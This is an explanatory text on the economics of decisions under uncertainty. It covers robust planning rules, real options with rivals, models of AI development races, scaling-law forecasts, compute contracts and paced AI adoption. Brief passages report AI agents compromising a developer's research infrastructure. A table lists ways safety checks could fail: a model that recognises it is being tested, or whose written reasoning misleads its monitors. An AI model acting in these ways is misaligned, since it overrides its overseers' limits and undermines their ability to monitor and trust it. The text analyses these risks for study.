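Critics object that these methods still depend on judgments about probability, which people make implicitly when they choose which futures to test. If a plan fails in 5% of the simulated futures, for example, that figure is a poor guide to the real risk unless the simulations reflect how likely each future is.

The problem is especially clear with a rule called least worst regret, where regret is the extra cost of not having known the outcome in advance. In the capacity example, a company following the rule would build 150. It would then pay 100 more than necessary if demand were 50 or 200, and no other amount has a smaller maximum regret. But adding a future in which demand is 400 raises the amount to 283, even though nobody has said how likely that future is. Ofgem's *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), a report for Britain's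 energy regulator, discusses concerns about using this rule.

Helgeson's account of the Boston study suggests that planners can wait to estimate probabilities until they know which differences between futures matter to the decision, and then ask experts only about those. In Boston, scientists would have to estimate only the chance that the climate will be too dry. In the capacity example, a company choosing between a capacity of 100 and 200 needs to know only whether the chance of demand above 100 is more than one in three. Managers who put that chance at 10% and 25% can agree to build 100. Adding a future with a demand of 400 does not change their decision unless it raises the chance above one in three.

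This answers much of the objection by making the necessary judgment explicit and easier to agree on. Helgeson acknowledges a drawback, though. "Too dry" covers both a slight shortage and a severe one, and the dividing line may be less useful for judging a different plan, such as a new reservoir. A company that could afford late capacity for a demand of 200 but would go bankrupt at 400 also needs to know how far above 100 demand might go. Nobody will ask how likely a demand of 400 is unless someone includes it among the futures to test.

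## How rivals change the value of waiting and flexibility

The 180-or-40 project was still available to the investor after a period of waiting. Suppose instead that a rival takes it during the wait with probability r. Investing now is still worth 10, but waiting is worth only

36 × (1 − r).

The investor should therefore wait if r is below about 0.72 and invest at once if it is higher. Waiting is still the better choice under a moderate threat, since it is worth 18 even if the rival has a 50% chance of taking the project.

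By contrast, a rival who can still win after the investor has paid makes investing now less valuable. If the rival has a chance s of finishing first and leaving the investor with nothing, investing now is worth 110 × (1 − s) − 100, which is negative once s is above about 9%. Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R & D with Rivalry*, similarly found that the threat of a rival can dissuade a firm from research it would otherwise have pursued.

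Both calculations treat the rival's move as random. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* points out that this does not explain why rivals enter when they do. The rival also makes a decision, based on what it expects the investor to do.

### When either firm can move first

Suppose two identical firms can take the project, and both will learn the return after one period. If they try to invest at the same time, a coin toss decides which gets the project, and the other pays nothing. The table gives one firm's expected value.

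| Its choice | If the rival invests now | If the rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 5 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 18 |

Each firm does best by copying the other. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both firms to wait, and also for both to invest, because in each case neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. A firm should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will invest now is below about 62%.

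If the low return is 60 instead of 40, the firms no longer both wait. Investing now is then worth 20 to a firm whose rival waits, which is less than the 36 a firm with no rival could get by waiting, but more than the 18 it expects if both wait. Each firm will invest now whatever the other does, and each ends up with 10 instead of 18. Adding firms can have the same effect. With four firms and the original returns, waiting is worth 9 to each firm if all of them wait, while investing first is worth 10.

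Pre-emption means investing early to stop a rival from investing first, and it is most severe when firms can invest at any moment. In an earlier example, a lone investor with an opportunity that cost 100 did best to wait until its value reached 200. If the first of two firms to invest gets everything, a firm that expects its rival to invest at 200 should invest at 199. The rival should then invest at 198, and so on down to 100, where there is no profit left. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, notes that in this extreme case the option to delay has no value and the usual net present value test gives the right answer.

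The second firm to adopt a technology often still earns something. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that, in this case, the threat of pre-emption leaves two competing firms with equal gains. If adopting first were more profitable, each firm would try to adopt slightly before the other, until the advantage was gone. This result does not generally hold for more than two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if pre-emption brings only a small gain, both firms may adopt late, at the time that is best for them jointly.

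### Why rivals sometimes wait

Weeds studied two firms competing for a patent whose value changes randomly. Each can pay a fixed cost to start research, which then has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment. The first success wins the patent, so a firm that starts early has an advantage but may still lose. The following figures give the patent value at which each firm starts, as a multiple of the research cost. They apply Weeds's formulas with an interest rate of 4%, volatility of 40% and no expected growth in the patent's value.

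| Average time one firm needs to succeed | A firm with no rival | First of two rivals | Second of two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 6.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

When research is fast, a head start is valuable, so the first rival starts long before a lone firm would. When research is slow, a head start is worth less, and starting would prompt the other firm to start sooner, so both firms wait longer than a lone firm would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end. Greater volatility also makes joint waiting more likely.

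However, the firms in the 20-year case may still race if each fears that the other is about to start, because joint waiting is not the only equilibrium. Weeds expects them to wait because both would be better off, but this requires some trust. Two firms that cooperated would do better still by starting one project sooner and adding the second later. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* uses a different model, in which firms can invest several times, and finds that high volatility leads rivals to invest together at the best time for society.

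### Giving up an option on purpose

In *Real Options and Game Theory*, Weeds (2002) describes a conference where a consultant recommended keeping options open. A delegate from a telecoms company replied that another consultant from the same firm had just advised his company to act decisively. Both consultants could have been right, because keeping an option open can protect a company against chance but weaken it against a rival.

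Suppose a company is building a plant, and a rival will then decide whether to enter its market. If the rival stays out, the company earns 100. If the rival enters and the company keeps producing, the company earns 20 and the rival loses 10. If the company instead converts the plant to make something else, it earns 40 and the rival earns 60.

If the plant can be converted, the rival will enter, because it knows that the company will prefer 40 to 20. If the plant cannot be converted, the rival will stay out, because it expects to lose 10. The company therefore earns 100 with the inflexible plant and 40 with the flexible one. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment a central idea in the study of conflict.

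A commitment works only if the rival sees it before deciding and believes it is irreversible. It is also risky, because the company gets 20 instead of 40 if the rival enters anyway. In this example, the inflexible plant is the better choice if the chance of entry is below 75%.

### When public information harms everyone

Free information never lowers the expected result of a rational person deciding alone, but it can harm a group. Suppose one of two companies will have a research budget of 180 next year and the other 20, and each is equally likely to get the larger budget. As in the earlier hedging example, the value of research is proportional to the square root of spending. If the companies agree now to share the money equally, each will have 100 for certain.

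Now suppose a free and perfectly accurate forecast reveals which company will be lucky before they can sign. The lucky company will refuse to share, so before the forecast each company faces an even chance of 180 or 20, which is worth only as much to it as a certain 80. The prospect of the forecast therefore makes both companies worse off by the equivalent of 20. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of loss in 1971.

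The theorem about free information assumes that learning leaves the decision maker's other options unchanged. It does not apply here because the forecast changes what the other company will do, which removes the option of sharing. A company that saw the forecast in secret would still benefit, since it could agree to share when the forecast was unfavorable and refuse when it was favorable.

### Research projects that are too alike

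Competing researchers have less reason to choose different approaches than a single organisation has when it runs parallel projects. Suppose two researchers compete for a prize of 100. Approach A has a 50% chance of working, and approach B has an independent 30% chance. If both succeed, each researcher is equally likely to be first and take the prize. If they use the same approach, they succeed or fail together.

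If one researcher uses A, the other can expect 25 from A and 22.5 from B, so both choose A. The chance that anyone succeeds is then 50%, compared with 65% if they chose different approaches. The second researcher will choose B only if its chance of working is above one in three, but society gains more from a second project on B than on A if B has any chance of working, assuming the two approaches cost the same.

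In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) found this bias under fairly general conditions. A researcher who switches to a different approach makes a rival's success more valuable to that rival, but has no reason to count this benefit. In the example, switching to B would raise the other researcher's expected prize from 25 to 42.5.

Dasgupta and Maskin also found that competitors spend too much on improving their chances of winning and often take too much risk. Suppose a rival's invention is equally likely to have any quality between 4 and 5, and only the better invention earns anything. A firm that widens its range from 4–5 to 3–6 gains about 0.28 on average, but society gains only 0.22 because the rival loses the difference. The firm may therefore pay more for the riskier project than it is worth to society.

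These results are theoretical, and the one about risk depends on good outcomes being likely enough. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that some parallel work is worthwhile, so the fact that scientists often make the same discovery independently does not show that there is too much duplication.

### When the harm falls on others

A firm that loses an opportunity to a rival loses the opportunity's full value, but society loses nothing if the rival uses it just as well. The threat of pre-emption therefore reduces the value of waiting more for the firm than for society. The gap is larger if investing too early also harms outsiders.

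Suppose the project that returns 180 or 40 also does 50 of damage to outsiders when it returns 40. If two firms rush to invest, they share an expected gain of 10 while outsiders lose 25 on average, so the total is −15. If both firms wait and the project goes ahead only if it will return 180, the total is 36. Rushing therefore costs the firms 26 between them and outsiders 25. If the investing firm had to pay for the damage, investing immediately would be worth −15, and neither firm would rush.

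Competitors may take a risk even when they would share the harm. Suppose the first firm to deploy a technology wins a prize of 50, but deployment has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of two firms 400. If the rival is going to deploy anyway, a firm that stays out loses 80 on average. If it competes and has an even chance of deploying first, it loses only 55 on average. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 80 in both cases, so a worse catastrophe would not change the firm's choice.

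Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses this cancellation to explain why rivals might deploy advanced AI even when they expect the result to be negative. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which they deploy, and that making developers liable or sharing the prize can prevent it. The argument depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In the example, a firm that trusted its rival to hold back would also hold back, because deploying alone would be worth −30.

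### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

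If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, the extra chance of a disaster if the team would have won anyway. These are equal when

s = μ/(en),

and if this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity therefore both make the race more dangerous. The following figures, calculated from the model's formulas, show how the chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know.

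| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when even the winner is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks when the second team is close behind. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which is another case where information harms a group.

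This result about information is sensitive to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their version, a team with score k₁ beats a team with score k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

In this formula, e is the constant of about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, and 65% if m is 6. In one example, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when m is below about 6, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Above that, making them public is more dangerous.

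Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed it was far behind the Soviet Union and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Such cases make the mechanism plausible but do not test the model.

Others question how the model treats safety. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a reader objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to work at all, which would limit how far they could reduce it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead have firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. They also find that more competitors mean more risk. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always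 speeds up the race, but with few firms it can also make it safer. According to UChicago Harris (2026), their model also implies that a firm that credibly commits to going more slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too. As with the inflexible plant, the firm gains by limiting its own choices.

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the chance of a later setback. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor participants' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose unsafe development.

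Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with the odds nearly doubling in the main analyses. They also tended to play more safely when ahead and less safely when behind, but the evidence for this was weaker, with a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so the findings need repeating. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not show how people would behave if a disaster harmed everyone.

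## Developing AI systems in stages

A large AI model takes months to train, and the developer cannot recover the cost if the result disappoints. Developers therefore test their methods on much smaller models first. These prototypes are unusually informative because one property of a model changes so regularly with scale that developers can forecast it before paying for the full run.

That property is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over a long text.

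### Forecasting a large run from small ones

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power ("compute"), data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A common form of the curve is

L(C) = c + a × C^(−b).

Here C is the training compute, c is a floor that more compute cannot lower, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from small runs.

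Suppose a company trains three small models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute, and their losses are 1.90, 1.30 and 1.00. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 0.60 and the second by 0.30, half as much. If the pattern continues, the next two hundredfold increases will lower it by 0.15 and 0.075, so a run with 100 million units should have a loss of 0.775. More compute would never bring the loss below 0.70 under this pattern. Together the three small runs use about 0.01% of the compute of the large one.

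The smooth curve makes the forecast look more robust than it is. If the third loss had been 1.02 instead of 1.00, the same calculation would predict 0.83 for the large run. A small error in one small run more than doubles in the forecast, so it is worth doing more than three small runs.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a real forecast of this kind. The researchers fitted such a curve to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, they accurately predicted its final loss on OpenAI's own code. A forecast made after the run has started can still be useful, because if the loss departs from the expected path, the developer can stop and look for a fault before spending the rest of the money.

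### A curve belongs to one method

The forecast assumes that the large run uses the same method as the small ones. Companies also use small runs to choose between methods, which is harder because some improvements help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times the compute.

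The next table adds a second method to the example. This method's loss has the same floor, but each hundredfold increase in compute removes 55% of the remaining gap instead of 50%.

| Compute | Loss with the first method | Loss with the second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 100 million | 0.775 | 0.757 |

A company that stopped testing at 100 units would reject the second method, but at full scale the first method would need about six times as much compute to match it. Davidson describes making this comparison by finding the new model's performance on the old method's curve and reading off how much compute the old method would have needed.

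Some discoveries from very small training runs do carry over to larger ones. The Muon optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, became known through a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. The Chinese company Moonshot later used a variant to train its much larger model, Kimi K2. In a summary of evidence from the contest, 4o4-ai warns that the contest's record includes only successful ideas, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a good result at that scale is misleading.

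Forecasting a company's progress over several years is harder than forecasting a single run, because the methods keep changing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next piece of code a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

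The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to these data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Extending the earlier trend a year beyond February 2026 would have overestimated the loss by about 0.13, which is more than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

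The cause of the change is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, the steep line would partly reflect catching up and be a poor guide to later years. The measurement is also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample of code is small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, which can change the score. The post still says the acceleration is probably real.

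### What small runs predict poorly

Loss is an average over a model's predictions, while people buy models for particular abilities. The GPT-4 report also describes successful forecasts of performance on some programming problems, but other abilities surprised the researchers. One test has models judge whether a bet was sensible when its outcome suggests the opposite. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a curve fitted to the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

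Forecasts of test scores have since improved. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple curve can predict accuracy on several popular tests directly from the training budget, if the amount of data per parameter stays the same. This helps with abilities that already have a test. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models and found that performance improves at different rates on different kinds of text, which forecasts of the smooth average conceal.

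Small pretraining runs also cannot show what later training will add. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

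Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this missing part for models that anyone can download. Among such models with the same loss, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading private models.

The safety of a finished system may be the hardest property to forecast. Tests on a small model that cannot operate a computer for hours cannot show how a larger model that can will behave. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran their training. Safety becomes clear late, as reliability did in the weapons programmes that Scherer studied. Cheap training runs can forecast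 the expensive model's loss, but developers cannot settle how it will behave until they have trained it.

### When AI makes experiments cheaper

One response to these gaps is to run more small experiments, and AI agents now do much of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 standard days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's compute had also grown.

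A second report followed in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main results:

| Research task | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

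Agents' results vary widely around these averages. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. Agents are also expensive, with some researchers using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do in real research. At an 80% success rate, the forecast tasks are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI's agents actually complete.

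When agents reduce the cost of preparing an experiment, its total cost falls by a smaller proportion because the compute still has to be paid for. Suppose an experiment takes $4,000 of researchers' time and $6,000 of compute, and agents reduce the first cost to $1,000. A fixed budget then pays for about 43% more experiments. If every chip is already busy and the company cannot get more, it can run no more experiments of that size, and faster preparation only lengthens the queue. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster work on code shifts the constraint to hardware and checking in this way, and OpenAI likewise expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

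There are signs of such queues outside AI companies. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer backlog is not a loss in itself, since scientists don't have to test weak hypotheses.

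As AI produces more ideas, choosing between them becomes more important. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which 10 are good, and can run only 10 full tests. If it picks at random, it will find one good idea on average. A screen that uses little compute, and passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, would leave 26 candidates, 8 of them good. The laboratory would then find about three good ideas in its 10 full tests. With only 20 ideas, 2 of them good, the same screen would raise the average from 1 to about 1.7. Small training runs are this kind of screen, so they become more valuable as the number of ideas grows. But a company that relies on them more heavily will also miss more of the methods that work only at large scale.

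### Computing capacity as an early commitment

Compute cannot be increased quickly. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, another series of LessWrong posts, Nesov expects that by 2028 companies will have installed only a fraction of the chip systems Nvidia has announced for 2027, and most of them by 2029. A developer therefore has to reserve capacity before it knows which models it will train or how many customers they will attract.

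Contracts divide this risk in different ways. In September 2025 the data-centre company Nebius disclosed an agreement to supply Microsoft with capacity in several instalments, worth about $17.4 billion through 2031. Microsoft can order more, for a total of about $19.4 billion, and can cancel if Nebius misses its delivery dates and cannot offer a substitute. This right does not protect Microsoft if its own needs fall. CoreWeave, a competitor of Nebius, stated when it went public in 2025 that customers typically pay 15% to 25% of a contract in advance and owe the rest whether or not they use the capacity. Nvidia also agreed that year to buy, until April 2032, capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, which gives CoreWeave some protection.

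The value of such terms depends on the losses from building too much or too little. Suppose a developer has to reserve capacity at $10 billion a gigawatt, and each gigawatt it uses will bring in $14 billion. It is equally likely to need one gigawatt or three.

| Contract | Profit if it needs one gigawatt ($ billion) | Profit if it needs three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve one | 4 | 4 | 4 |
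| Reserve three | −16 | 12 | −2 |
| Reserve one and pay $2 billion for the right to add two | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Reserve three, with the right to cancel two for 25% of their price | −1 | 12 | 5.5 |

Each unused gigawatt costs the developer $10 billion, and each missing one costs it $4 billion in lost profit, so without a right to expand or cancel, it should reserve only one gigawatt. The right to expand is worth up to $4 billion. The right to cancel makes the large reservation better than the small one if the cancellation charge is below 40%. If each gigawatt brought in $30 billion, having too little capacity would lose more than having too much, and the developer should reserve three gigawatts even without the right to cancel. Two companies can therefore disagree about whether the industry is overbuilding simply because they expect different profits from each chip.

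The table gives spare capacity no value, but developers usually find another use for it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the decline. One week at one company is weak evidence, but it fits researchers' accounts of what they did. In the example, reserving three gigawatts would be the better plan if each spare gigawatt were worth more than $6 billion in other work.

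This flexibility can make a developer more willing to halt a dangerous project, because halting costs less if the chips can be used for something else. But a developer that has already paid for its capacity has more reason to continue, like the oil company that had bought access to its next stage.

### Safety research for early and late dangers

Safety research also takes a long time, and nobody knows when its results will be needed. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things being equal, researchers should give extra weight to dangers that might come early, because only work done soon can help with those, while many more people will have worked on later dangers by the time they arrive.

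A simple version of the model assumes that each doubling of effort brings the same benefit, so the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total. Suppose dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 5 years and an 80% chance of arriving in 20, and that people will have done 10 units of safety work by the early date and 100 by the late one. An extra unit aimed at the early case is worth 0.2/10 = 0.02, and one aimed at the late case is worth 0.8/100 = 0.008. The next unit should therefore go to the early case, even though it is only a quarter as likely. The same is true whenever the probability of the early case is above about 9%.

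This result applies only to the next unit of work, and the value of adding another researcher to the early case falls as more turn to it. The model also does not imply that early work is always better aimed. Toby Ord, in a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, pointed out that people who act long before a danger cannot see clearly what form it will take and may solve the wrong problem. Ord thought that work which changes a field's direction or helps it grow is better done early, and detailed work on a specific threat later. A funder can act on both arguments by supporting safeguards for existing systems while training researchers who could work on whatever comes later.

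Research agendas include both kinds of hedging. In February 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from the premise that powerful AI by 2030 is plausible, and focuses on measures that developers can quickly add to current methods.

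OpenAI is betting more on the later period. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes that the same system will do safety research. If that works, most safety work will take place shortly before the danger, and much of what people do by hand today will matter little. Research on how to tell whether an automated researcher's work can be trusted will still matter, because the rest of the plan depends on it. OpenAI acknowledges that safety may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee it, which would give outsiders some warning.

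### Safety methods that could fail together

Twenty-one research areas are not necessarily independent chances of success, because several methods may depend on the same assumption. Backup generators beside the same river have a similar weakness, since one flood could disable them all.

| Assumption | Methods that depend on it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Models write down the reasoning they act on | Monitoring written reasoning, investigating incidents from transcripts | A model reasons without writing, or its text misleads |
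| Models behave in tests as they do in use | Safety evaluations, simulated attacks | A model recognises that it is in a test |
| AI systems can judge other AI systems | AI monitors, AI-assisted grading, automated safety research | The judge has the same blind spots as the system it judges |
| Large models resemble the small ones that came before | Most experiments on current models | A new training method changes behaviour abruptly |

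DeepMind's researchers list the last assumption as one of five behind their approach. They expect no large, sudden jumps in capability relative to the compute and research effort invested. Methods that inspect a model's internal calculations avoid the first two assumptions, but they still need the fourth because researchers develop them on current models. Ordinary computer security, such as limiting what an agent can reach, does not require anyone to understand the model's reasoning, but a capable enough agent may find a way through.

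Suppose four methods all depend on an assumption that has a 60% chance of being true, and if it is true, each method has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 56%. A fifth method of the same kind would add less than 2 percentage points, while an unrelated method with a 10% chance of working would add more than 4. The unrelated method would be a better choice than the fifth as long as its chance of working was above about 4.3%.

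## How fast to deploy an AI technology whose harms are uncertain

Training and testing an AI system does not reveal everything that will happen once millions of people use it. Governments and companies have to decide how fast to adopt the technology while they are still learning about its harms. Some economic models of this decision favour delay and others favour early use. Their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about where information about the harms comes from.

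### If the news comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a planner who decides when each sector of the economy should switch to a new technology such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will happen at a random date, and some of the sectors using the technology will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models even after finding that they harm learning. The planner learns only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous, no matter how many sectors are using it.

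Let N and O be a sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies. In the main version of the model, the sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(r − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster occurs if it is, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The bracketed term is the value lost in that case, where D is the yearly damage as a multiple of N, r is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the two growth rates.

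Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a 20% initial chance that the technology is dangerous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is, and a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The following figures come from applying their formula.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should use it if it grows by 2.6% a year | Sectors that should use it if it grows by 3.8% a year |
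|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and then accelerate. After the early years, the planner should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly than a slower-growing one. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so raising growth from 2.6% to 3.8% makes the damage term seven times as large for the same current output. When growth is high, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a few years' delay barely reduces them.

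This result holds only if the damage is at least as large as the technology's whole output. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster, though still gradual, adoption. People who disagree about whether rapid progress is a reason for caution may therefore be disagreeing about how bad the worst outcome would be.

Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. In one illustration, damage is measured as a multiple of output, and the damage to a firm is the square root of the damage to society. Firms then finish adopting after about 31 years instead of 43 at the lower growth rate, and after 40 instead of 59 at the higher one. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order, since AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but cannot correct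 the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

### If only use reveals the harm

The decision-maker in Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) is again a planner acting for society, but this planner discovers harm only if people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without anyone adopting the technology.

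Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, full use also causes damage of 40 per period, for a net loss of 30. Benefit and damage are both proportional to use, and second-period amounts are discounted by a factor of 0.9. If half of society uses a harmful technology in the first period, there is a 50% chance of discovering the harm in time for the second. Full use is certain to reveal it by then. A laboratory, where one is available, is also certain to find it in time. The table shows the best level of first-period use in Gans's model with these figures.

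| How people learn of the harm | Whether they can stop using it | 20% chance of harm | 26% chance of harm | 30% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not learn | Yes or no | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 69% | 47% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a 30% chance of harm, full use in the first period loses 2 on average but shows whether the technology is safe. If people can stop using a harmful technology, that knowledge is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, so early adoption is worth 6.3 − 2 = 4.3. If using the technology taught them nothing, they should never adopt it.

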